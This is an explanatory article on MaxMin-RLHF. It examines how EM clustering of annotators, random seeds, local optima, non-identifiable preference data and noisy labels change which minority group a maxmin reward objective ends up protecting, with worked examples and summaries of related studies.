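# Unstable annotator clusters and which minorities a maxmin reward objective protects

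## How a maxmin objective finds the group it protects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of fitting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a statistical model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses that the statistical model scores highly. Standard RLHF learns one way of scoring responses for everybody. This works well enough when people mostly agree, but when they don't, the scores tend to reflect the larger group's preferences.

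Maxmin methods are an attempt to repair this. They sort the people who made the comparisons into clusters, learn a separate score for each cluster, and train the language model to maximise the score of the worst-off cluster, hence the name. The procedure estimates the clusters from the comparisons, without a minority specified in advance. A second fit to the same data from a different starting point may return different clusters and so protect different people. Few papers report how often this happens.

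### From preference labels to a trained policy

An annotator is a real or simulated person who reads a prompt and two or more responses and says which response is best. The recorded choice is a preference label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such comparisons are used because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can say what makes it acceptable.

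A reward model turns the labels into scores. It is a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a number to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

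Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score (a reward offset) doesn't change them. The offset is harmless with one reward model but can cause problems when a method compares scores from several.

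Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected. A label to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss. A label to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3.

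The last stage trains the language model itself. In this setting it goes by the name of policy, and one should picture it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Training solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the closed-form solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when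 $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

Suppose 80% of the labels come from people who prefer response A to response B nine times in ten, and 20% come from people who prefer B nine times in ten. A single reward model's best prediction of how often A is preferred is the average, $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which gives A a lead of about one point. The majority's own reward function would give A a lead of 2.2 points, and the minority's would give B the same lead. With many candidate responses, a single model doesn't simply follow the majority. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and unconstrained scores, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favors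 broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the maxmin method, used simulated annotators to measure how the relative size of two groups affects a single reward model's accuracy. One group wanted answers that a schoolchild could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's held-out choices and 70% of the other's. When the majority was twice as large as the minority, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42%, worse than a coin toss. Accuracy for the majority stayed near 72%.

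The same paper offers an impossibility theorem that doesn't hold in general. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far the single-reward policy falls short of what a given group could have had, and the bound grows with the weighted average distance between that group's preferences and everyone else's. But if two opposed groups are the same size and a third group's preferences lie exactly midway between theirs, the pooled average matches the third group's preferences, and that group's shortfall is zero however far away the other two are. The case that motivates the method, in which one majority and one minority have diverging preferences, doesn't depend on the theorem holding in general.

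### Sorting annotators into clusters

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the population divides into a fixed number of subpopulations, each with its own reward function $r_u$. The probability of a label is then a mixture, $\sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$, where $p_u$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under $r_u$ and $\eta(u)$ is the weight of subpopulation $u$. If we knew which subpopulation each annotator belonged to, we could simply fit a separate reward model to each group's labels. We seldom know this, so the method has to infer the groups from the labels.

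A maxmin objective uses expectation-maximization (EM) to find the group it protects. EM alternates between assigning annotators to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward model. Its inputs are the labels identified by annotator, the number of clusters, a pretrained reward model to start each cluster from, and a stopping rule.

In the assignment step, the procedure takes all the labels of one annotator $h$ and asks under which reward model they would have been most probable:

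$$\hat{u}(h) = \arg\max_{u} \prod_{\text{labels of } h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big).$$

Suppose an annotator has given five labels. The first cluster's reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, whose product is 0.121. The second cluster's model gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, whose product is 0.101. Under hard assignment, the annotator goes entirely to the first cluster, although the labels are only 1.2 times as probable under its model. The alternative, soft assignment, would record the annotator as belonging 55% to the first cluster and 45% to the second.

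The assignment rule compares only the likelihoods and leaves out $\eta(u)$, the weight that the mixture formula gives each subpopulation. Textbook EM would first multiply each likelihood by the cluster's estimated share, so an annotator whose labels fit two clusters about equally would be weighted towards the larger one. Chakraborty and colleagues' rule gives a cluster of 54 people no such advantage over a cluster of six, but it doesn't improve the quality of a reward model trained on only six people's labels.

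The refitting step trains each cluster's reward model on the labels of its current annotators by minimising the loss above, as in ordinary reward modelling. The new reward models give new likelihoods, some annotators change cluster, and the cycle repeats until it meets the stopping rule. If each refit finds the best reward model for its cluster, no pass can make the labels less probable under their assigned clusters, so the procedure converges. It may converge to a local optimum rather than the best grouping, and which optimum it reaches depends on the initial reward models.

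Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached much the same design at about the same time in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They also group annotators into clusters and learn a reward model for each. Their assignment rule adds log-probabilities, while MaxMin-RLHF multiplies probabilities, but both rules pick the same cluster.

### Choosing whom to train for

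The clusters and their reward models now stay fixed, and the policy changes. The training goal is

$$\max_\pi \Big( \min_u \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \Big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

This objective is the same as in the single-reward case, except that the lowest cluster average replaces the average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

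At each iteration, the algorithm computes every cluster's average reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward, less the penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the policy moves at once. The algorithm therefore chooses the protected cluster, the one with the lowest estimated reward, anew at every iteration. For example, if two clusters have average rewards of 1.4 and 0.9, the algorithm updates the policy to raise the second cluster's reward. If the averages are 1.1 and 1.2 a few updates later, it switches to the first. One cluster may stay lowest throughout training, or two may keep trading places and share the updates.

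A toy example in the paper shows why this can help. A robot on a four-by-four grid distributes goods to two groups at different locations, and each group gets a reward only if the robot reaches it. If a route skips one group, the minimum reward is zero, however large the other group's reward. The maxmin route visits both groups because that is the only way to raise the minimum above zero.

The rewards were given in the toy example, but with a language model they are estimated. Nobody asks the annotators how well the policy serves them. Instead, the objective protects the cluster whose reward model gives the policy's responses the lowest average score.

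### How the method was tested

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-2 and a larger one with Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The small one used IMDb film reviews and simulated preferences from two groups. The majority supplied 80% of the preference data and wanted positive sentiment, while the minority supplied 20% and wanted brevity. A sentiment classifier decided which response the majority preferred, and length decided for the minority. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long-winded text, while the maxmin policy wrote text that was both positive and short. Because the researchers had constructed both groups and knew their preferences, this is evidence about the policy step but not about whether EM would have found the minority.

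The clustering test was part of the larger experiment, in which GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each of the three datasets had two opposed instructions: answer for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, be concise or be very informative, and be friendly and funny or be unfriendly. A group of 40 simulated users followed each instruction, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The test ran EM with two clusters on 60 users, 30 from each of two opposed groups. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right cluster.

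This result shows that the algorithm can work under conditions about as favorable as possible. The groups were the same size, the number of clusters was correct, and every member of a group followed the same written instruction. In two of the three datasets, the two groups' instructions were close to opposites. The paper and its appendices contain no clustering test with unequal groups and no repetition with other random seeds. The appendix plots the clustering result only for the schoolchild and PhD groups.

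It is easy to come away with a different impression, because unequal groups do appear in the results. The authors compared policies by their win rate against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Opposed groups | Maxmin | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild / PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
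| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The ratios describe the data used for the single-reward policies, while maxmin has one result per dataset, with no ratio given. The paper's headline gain for minorities, over 33%, matches the relative increase from 45.1 to 60.0 in the first row. The table shows that a single reward model serves a minority worse as the minority shrinks, and that a maxmin policy can serve two groups about equally. It does not show whether EM would still have found the smaller group at ten to one.

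Real annotators seem to form less distinct clusters than the 60 users who settled into theirs in four iterations. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) studied 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each person's preferences, then split the people into two clusters by the similarity of those lists. A single reward model for everybody picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, while the two cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. This is one preliminary experiment, it didn't group people by the likelihood rule, and accuracy this close to chance may only mean that the models were weak.

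MaxMin-RLHF has nonetheless become a point of reference. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) call it the de facto framework for handling diverse preferences from a fairness viewpoint. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) more cautiously lists it among methods that make preference aggregation more explicit, and adds that some of the links to social choice are not yet settled practice.

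### Membership and selection

A run is one complete fit of the clusters and reward models from one seed and one starting point. Each run determines which annotators are in which cluster and which cluster has the lowest reward. Both results matter for protection, and either can change while the other stays the same.

Two runs might divide 60 annotators in the same way, with 48 in one cluster and 12 in the other. In the first run, the average reward under the current policy is 0.8 for the large cluster and 0.6 for the small one, so training serves the 12. In the second run, the reward models come out a little differently and the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so training serves the 48. A different reward offset would be enough to change which cluster training serves.

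The small cluster could also come out lowest in both runs but contain different people. Suppose it holds 12 annotators who like short answers in the first run, and seven of those plus eight others who dislike technical vocabulary in the second. A log that recorded only the size rank of the protected cluster would show no change, even though five people had lost protection and eight had gained it. Comparing cluster numbers doesn't help either, because they are arbitrary, and cluster 1 in one run may hold the people of cluster 2 in the next. Runs have to be compared by which annotators are in each cluster.

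Some neighbouring methods face only one of these problems. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses a form of EM to learn clusters of users and a reward model for each, but then trains a separate policy for every cluster. A user in the wrong cluster gets a policy meant for other people, but because the clusters don't share a policy, there is no minimum to compute across them. Mukherjee and colleagues instead study the maxmin objective assuming that everyone's group is known, and mention clustering as a fallback in a footnote. Even with known groups, when they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, the maxmin policy served the minority worse as its share fell. The minority needed a share of roughly 20% to come near parity with the majority.

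MaxMin-RLHF with estimated clusters has both problems, and the first contributes to the second. Moving a few annotators from one cluster to another changes the labels used to train two reward models, which changes the average rewards the algorithm compares to find the lowest.

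## Random seeds and starting points

The simplest way to test how much protection depends on chance is to fit the same labels several times with different random seeds and compare which annotators end up in the protected cluster. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, which here can include the reward models' starting values, the order of the labels in training, and the cluster assigned to an annotator whose labels fit two clusters equally well. Because the labels stay the same, any difference between runs comes from the fitting procedure.

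### Measuring agreement between runs

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so comparing two runs starts with matching their clusters. The usual way is to count the members that each pair of clusters shares and choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every possibility.

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) gives an example from outside preference learning. It sorts 1,625 reasoning traces, the working that a language model writes before its answer, into four clusters using k-means, which puts each item in the cluster with the nearest centre. The paper repeats the fit from 50 random starts, matches each result to a reference clustering, and checks which cluster received most of the 251 traces from a second model. It was the same cluster in 42 runs and a different one in the other eight. The leading cluster's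 share stayed between 71% and 82% in all 50 runs, so the share alone would not have revealed the difference.

Matching gives every cluster a partner, even when the two have nobody in common. The next step is therefore to measure how good the match is. For a single cluster, Jaccard overlap divides the number of people who are in both versions of the cluster by the number who are in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

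Suppose a cluster of 5 loses two members and gains two others between runs. Three people are in both versions and seven are in at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If a cluster of 50 also loses two members and gains two, the overlap is 48/52, or 0.92.

The adjusted Rand index scores the whole partition with one number, by counting pairs of annotators who share a cluster. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the number of such pairs in each run, $S$ the number of pairs who share a cluster in both runs, and $N$ the number of all possible pairs. Then

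$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - S_1 S_2/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_1 + S_2) - S_1 S_2/N}.$$

The term $S_1 S_2/N$ is the expected value of $S$ if members were assigned to clusters at random while the cluster sizes stayed fixed. Identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

The overall score can be high even when a minority cluster has dissolved. Suppose 105 annotators form clusters of 50, 50 and 5, and the cluster of 5 exchanges two members with one of the large clusters between runs. Each run has 2,460 pairs of annotators who share a cluster, and 2,358 of those pairs are together in both runs. The index is 0.92, although the small cluster's overlap is only 0.43. If the small cluster exchanged all five members, its overlap would be zero and the index would still be 0.83. The large clusters dominate the index because each contains 1,225 pairs, while the small cluster contains ten. With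 only one large cluster, the two-member exchange would lower the index to 0.51, so much of the apparent stability comes from the large cluster that took no part in the exchange.

How much the seed appears to matter can also depend on which overall index is used. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which sorts texts by topic or intent, compares its results with reference labels over three seeds. On one dataset the adjusted Rand index averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Normalized mutual information, which measures how much one grouping reveals about another, averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.015. Without the texts whose reference label was "none", the adjusted Rand index rose to 0.89 and its standard deviation fell to 0.014. Most of the instability came from how the method handled this one residual group, which neither overall index could have shown.

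For a maxmin method, the most direct measure is the Jaccard overlap between the groups of people protected in each run. It doesn't require matching. A protected cluster of 12 that keeps seven members and gains eight, as in the earlier example, has an overlap of 7/20, or 0.35. If protection shifts from those 12 people to the other 48, the overlap is zero, even though the partition hasn't changed and its adjusted Rand index is 1.

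### How the starting point decides the clusters

EM can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, because reaching a better grouping would require making the fit worse first.

An invented population of 100 annotators shows how this can happen with preference labels. Twenty prefer short answers and 80 prefer long ones, while 30 prefer a casual tone and 70 a formal one. The two preferences are independent, so six annotators prefer answers that are both short and casual. Each annotator has labelled many pairs that differ only in length and many that differ only in tone, and follows their own preference nine times in ten. EM with hard assignment then sorts the annotators into two clusters.

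If the clustering starts close to a division by length, 30% of the annotators in each cluster prefer a casual tone, so both reward models learn the same mild preference for formality. An annotator's tone labels are then equally probable under both models. Only the length labels affect which cluster an annotator is assigned to, so annotators stay in their clusters. A division by tone persists in the same way.

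The division by tone fits the labels better, with an average combined loss of 0.90 on one length label and one tone label, against 0.97 for the division by length. But a run that has converged on the division by length can't move to the division by tone. If the smaller cluster has the lower reward in both cases, the maxmin objective protects the 20 people who like short answers in one run and the 30 who like a casual tone in the other. Only the six who want both are protected in both runs, a Jaccard overlap of 6/44, or 0.14. The adjusted Rand index between the two partitions is about zero.

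The people in each cluster in this example share a preference, so neither cluster is a statistical artifact. The population has four types, but a two-cluster model can represent only one of the two divisions, and the starting point determines which one.

If the clusters' reward models start out identical, soft assignment never separates them. Every annotator's labels are equally probable under each model, so all annotators get the same membership probabilities. Each refit then uses the same labels with the same relative weights, which produces identical copies of one reward model fitted to everybody. Hard assignment has to break the ties, so the tie-breaking rule determines the initial clusters. Starting every cluster from the same pretrained reward model is therefore safe only if something else separates the clusters, such as a random first assignment of annotators.

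Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, developed a soft-assignment version of EM that trains one policy per cluster directly on the labels, without separate reward models. Their pseudocode begins with copies of one language model and equal cluster shares, and exact updates from that start would keep the models identical. They took the starting assignments from k-means, as they explain in their discussion of limitations, and they acknowledge that EM is "sensitive to initialization and may converge to saddle points". A saddle point, such as a set of identical models, is a point where the fit can improve in some directions but not in others.

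Their experiments ran EM for five iterations. A fixed number of iterations may end before the clusters settle, and two unfinished runs can differ even if both were heading for the same solution. Researchers should therefore check that each run has converged before comparing seeds.

### Bad optima with unlimited data

Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily remove bad local optima. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* for Gaussian mixtures, in which data points scatter in bell-shaped clouds around several centres that EM has to locate. Bad local optima can remain even when the task ought to be easy because the data are unlimited, the clouds are well separated and equal in size and spread, and EM is given the number of clouds. The result disproved an earlier conjecture that every local optimum would be as good as the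 best one under these conditions.

Three centres on a line are enough to refute it. Two of them lie fairly close together, at $-R$ and $R$, and the third lies far away at $\gamma R$, where $\gamma$ is large. EM has a local optimum with one estimated centre near zero, between the close pair, and the other two near $\gamma R$. To improve on it, one of those two would have to cross the empty space to the close pair, and the fit would get worse on the way. As $R$ grows, the log-likelihood of this solution falls without limit below that of the true centres.

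Random starts often lead to this trap. The standard method draws the initial centres from the data points, so each of the three has a 2/3 probability of landing on the close pair. If the two regions are far enough apart and each receives at least one initial centre, the number of centres in each region never changes. In 22% of starts, one centre lands on the pair and two land on the distant cloud, and all of these starts fail.

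Jin and colleagues nest the same structure, with pairs of groups inside larger pairs, to show that the chance of success can shrink exponentially as the number of groups grows. Their recursion implies upper limits of about 50% for four groups, 8% for eight and 0.1% for sixteen. For a population nested this way, a practical number of restarts may not include a good one.

These figures don't transfer to preference data, where each annotator gives a few binary choices rather than a point in space, and the reward model is usually a neural network that starts from pretrained weights. The theorem also concerns soft assignment, and its mixtures are worst cases built to make EM fail. No comparable theorem appears to exist for hard assignment with Bradley-Terry rewards.

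The theorem shows that EM can fail to find the right groups even when they are distinct, equal in size and represented by enough data. It also shows a form of failure that would be particularly harmful under a maxmin objective. If a fit merges two small groups and splits a large one, neither minority has its own reward model, and part of the majority may become the worst-off cluster.

Jin and colleagues left the case of two groups open. In their example with true centres at $-4$ and $4$, the only solution besides the correct one is a saddle point where both estimated centres are zero. EM's success in sorting Chakraborty and colleagues' 60 simulated users into two equal groups is therefore weak evidence about how well it would sort users into three or more groups.

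### When different populations produce the same labels

Restarts can in principle expose a bad local optimum by finding a solution with a higher likelihood. They can't help when different populations would produce exactly the same labels. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, and even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't show which population is the true one.

Some non-identifiability is harmless. For example, renumbering the clusters changes no prediction. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They represent each person's reward function as a weighted combination of a few shared reward directions. Mixing the directions together and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate changes no reward, so two seeds can produce different directions but the same predicted preferences. For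 this reason, Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the combined reward functions.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a more serious kind arises when each person labels only one pair. They assume that a response's reward is $\beta \cdot \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists the features of the response and $\beta$ is the person's preference vector, the weight they give to each feature. Half the population has the vector $b$ and the other half has $-b$, so each half likes what the other dislikes. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the share of people who choose the first is

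$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(b \cdot d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-b \cdot d) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$. Every pair splits 50/50, whatever $b$ is. A population divided over length, a population divided over tone and a population that answers at random would all produce the same data. EM will still return clusters if asked for them, but their content can come only from the starting point and from chance patterns in the sample.

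Even a second label from each person helps. Suppose each half chooses its preferred response nine times in ten, and everyone labels two pairs in which $b$ gives the first response the same lead. A person's two answers then match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, compared with 0.5 if people answered at random. A dataset loses this information if it doesn't record which labels came from the same annotator.

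Chidambaram and colleagues give a condition under which many two-way labels determine one person's preference vector. The feature differences in that person's comparisons must span every dimension of the vector, which requires at least as many comparisons as features. The proof also assumes the exact probability of each choice is known, and a single label isn't enough to determine that probability. They conclude that a realistic reward model, which has a very large number of features, would need an extremely rich set of labels from each person. Finding a few clusters should take fewer labels per person, since the members of a cluster pool their labels, but the lemma doesn't give a number.

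The other remedy is to show people three responses and ask which is best. Suppose the first response leads the other two by 2.2 points under $b$ and trails them by 2.2 points under $-b$. People with the vector $b$ choose it 82% of the time and people with $-b$ choose it 5% of the time, for an average of 44%. Random answers would give 33%. The symmetry disappears because people who dislike the first response split their choices between the other two.

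The general result is a theorem in econometrics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. With infinitely many people and one choice each, the distribution of preference vectors is uniquely determined under four conditions:

- Each choice offers at least three options.
- The features of the responses vary freely in a region around zero.
- People's preferences are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
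- The distribution's moments are finite and don't grow too fast, which excludes very heavy tails.

The theorem assumes linear rewards and shows only that the labels have a single correct explanation. EM can still get stuck before reaching it.

### The personality experiment

To compare two-way and three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities. They used 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. Two personalities had exactly opposite preference vectors and each made up 30% of users, while the third made up 40%. Every user made a single choice, between two phrases in one version and among three in the other. The researchers trained a set of policies from the language model Mistral 7B and scored each personality by the policy that suited it best.

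| Accuracy (%) | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| k-means, two-way choices | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| k-means, three-way choices | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| One policy for everybody | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Personalities known in advance | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

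With two-way choices, EM did little better than chance for the two opposite personalities, as expected from the proof. Three-way choices raised its accuracy by 6.9 points for the first personality and 3.4 points for the second, but lowered it by 1.7 points for the third. These results somewhat support the theory, but the gap to the last row is still large, perhaps partly because the researchers trained that row's policies on ample data.

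The experiment doesn't show that identification caused the improvement, because a choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two. K-means also gained up to 1.6 points from the third option. The table gives one figure for each method and personality, with no spread across seeds. The score uses the best available policy for each personality, so it doesn't measure how many users EM put in the right cluster.

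The number of clusters may also cause instability. The researchers tuned it and settled on four, although the simulated population had three personalities. A fourth cluster has to split a real group or collect people from several, and nothing in the population determines which it does.

In a second experiment, the same researchers simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, based on each country's answers to opinion polls. Each user answered 32 questions instead of one. EM reached accuracies between 71% and 77% for the four countries, close to the 70% to 78% reached when the researchers knew each user's country, as one would hope with many labels per person. But a single policy for everybody reached 68% to 75%, so the experiment could show only a small benefit from clustering.

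### EM with two, three and five clusters

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, tested the clustering procedure from MaxMin-RLHF on a more varied population. They used 200 simulated personas based on real people's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another, and they summarised each persona's preferences in a vector of 2,880 numbers. They then sampled 4,000 users from these personas with replacement and gave each user five pairs to label.

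EM assigned each user to exactly one cluster and ran until the assignments stopped changing. Each cluster's reward function started as the single-reward estimate plus random noise, so the starting point depended on the seed. The researchers wanted to estimate the population's average preferences, and they judged EM by how much the membership-weighted average of its clusters differed in direction from the true average.

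Two clusters gave a better estimate than one reward function for everybody, but performance degraded with three and five. Aouad and colleagues suspect that dividing the users left too much variance in each cluster's estimate, or that EM converged to "spurious stationary points", where it stops without reaching the best solution. The first explanation is plausible because, with five equal clusters, each would have only 4,000 of the 20,000 labels to estimate 2,880 parameters.

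Repeating EM on the same labels, and then on a fresh sample of labels, could tell the two explanations apart. If variance is the problem, runs on the same labels should mostly agree, and a fresh sample should change the result. If EM gets stuck, runs on the same labels should disagree, and some should fit better than others. Aouad and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs, so their results don't show whether the runs agreed.

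Their measure also can't show whether the right people were grouped together. If one user moves from the first cluster to the second and a similar user moves the other way, the population average hardly changes, but a maxmin objective may now protect a different person. There was also no correct partition to recover, because the population consisted of 200 distinct personas rather than two, three or five types. Several quite different partitions of such a population may fit almost equally well.

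### When the best fit is the wrong one

The standard precaution against local optima is to restart EM several times and keep the run with the highest likelihood. This assumes that the best-fitting solution is also the right one. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it isn't. The study concerns ensembles of language models, not annotators with different values. Nine small language models answer the same questions, and EM estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers had an answer key, so they could check afterwards which solutions were right.

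They split 1,560 questions into training and test halves in ten ways and ran EM from 25 starting points on each split. One version of EM used each language model's distribution of answers across eight samples per question. With this version, 247 of the 250 runs reached the same solution, which answered between 75% and 80% of the test questions correctly, depending on the split. The other three reached a degenerate solution with a far lower likelihood, so keeping the best-fitting run would have discarded them.

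In the other version, each language model contributed one answer per question, and the ranking reversed. The solution from the default starting point answered 71% to 75% of the test questions correctly. On every split, however, EM could also reach a degenerate solution with a higher likelihood, and 66 of the 250 runs ended there. That solution gave the strongest language models very low reliabilities and treated each answer they chose as evidence against that answer. It was right about 9% of the time. Choosing the run with the highest likelihood would have selected this solution on all ten splits.

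Likelihood measures how well a solution explains the data under the model's own assumptions. Rozza and colleagues assume, among other things, that the language models make their errors independently and that all wrong answers are equally likely. When these assumptions are only approximately true and each participant supplies little evidence, a false solution can have a slightly higher likelihood than the true one. The same could happen with annotators, since the Bradley-Terry model and a fixed number of clusters are also approximations, but this experiment doesn't show how often it would.

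The degenerate fits were fairly easy to detect without the answer key. Rozza and colleagues repeated the version with one unit of evidence on every group of three language models, and 58 of the 84 fits were degenerate. On one split, the degenerate fits agreed with the most common answer on 17% of questions on average, compared with 67% for the others. Flagging fits with less than 40% agreement caught 54 of the 58 and wrongly flagged two others. This check would be unsafe for clusters of annotators, because a genuine minority may also disagree with the most common answer, and there is no answer key to distinguish it from a degenerate fit.

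## Noisy labels and too few labels per person

Even a procedure that always found the right reward models would put some annotators in the wrong cluster, because a few labels are weak evidence of what a person prefers. People make mistakes, lose concentration and answer questions they have no opinion on. The assignment step treats the resulting labels as information about their values.

### From wrong labels to the wrong cluster

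Suppose two groups disagree about one kind of question, such as whether an answer should be blunt or tactful. On these questions each annotator picks their own group's side 70% of the time. Both reward models are already correct and stay fixed, so the only thing left to settle is who belongs where. The likelihood rule of MaxMin-RLHF then reduces to counting: an annotator joins the cluster whose side they took more often. With five labels, a person lands in the wrong cluster if three or more of them go against their own group:

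$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{5-k} = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 \approx 0.163.$$

The error rate of 16.3% is the same for both groups, but the larger group has more people to misplace. In a population of 100 split 80/20, about 13 majority members join 17 true minority members in the minority cluster, so its contamination, the share of members who don't belong there, is 44%. With a 95/5 split, about 15 majority members join four minority members, and contamination reaches 79%.

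| Labels per person | In the wrong cluster | Contamination, 80/20 split | Contamination, 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 63% | 89% |
| 5 | 16% | 44% | 79% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% | 68% |
| 15 | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 25 | 2% | 7% | 25% |

Only labels on the dividing questions help place a person in the right group. If one comparison in five raises such a question, collecting 25 useful labels takes 125 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues gave each simulated user five pairs in total. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that people pick their own side 70% of the time. If they do so 80% of the time, 6% of them end up in the wrong group after five labels, and contamination in the 95/5 population falls to 54%. At 90%, contamination falls to 14%.

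A contaminated cluster can look pure when judged by its own labels, because the majority members in it are the ones whose labels happened to favor the minority. In the 95/5 population with five labels per person, 67% of the labels in the minority cluster favor the minority, close to the 70% expected in a pure cluster. If the same people labelled new questions, the figure would be 39%.

A minority cluster can form even when there is no minority. If 100 people all hold the majority's preference, about 16 of them still land in the opposite cluster, and 64% of those people's labels take a side that none of them favors. Refitting the reward models doesn't correct this. The opposite cluster's model learns a 64% preference for that side, the main cluster's model learns a 77% preference for the other, and nobody changes cluster, so EM has converged. The opposite cluster's training labels look much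 like those of the minority cluster in the 95/5 population, although that cluster contained about four real minority members.

### Contamination and absorption

One defence is to demand stronger evidence before placing someone in a small cluster. Textbook EM does this through the weights for cluster size that the MaxMin-RLHF rule leaves out. In the 95/5 population, the odds that an annotator belongs to the minority become

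$$\frac{5}{95} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of labels on the minority's side minus the number on the majority's. Four labels out of five give $m = 3$ and odds of 0.67, which still favor the majority. Only five out of five will do, with odds of 3.6. A true minority member gives five such labels with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%. The majority cluster therefore takes in the other 83% of the minority, a loss called absorption.

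The choice of rule amounts to a choice of threshold. For the 95/5 population with five labels each, the possible thresholds work out as follows:

| Labels needed to join the minority cluster | Minority members in it | Majority members in it | Contamination | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (no weights) | 4.2 | 15.5 | 79% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 (weights for size) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22% | 83% |

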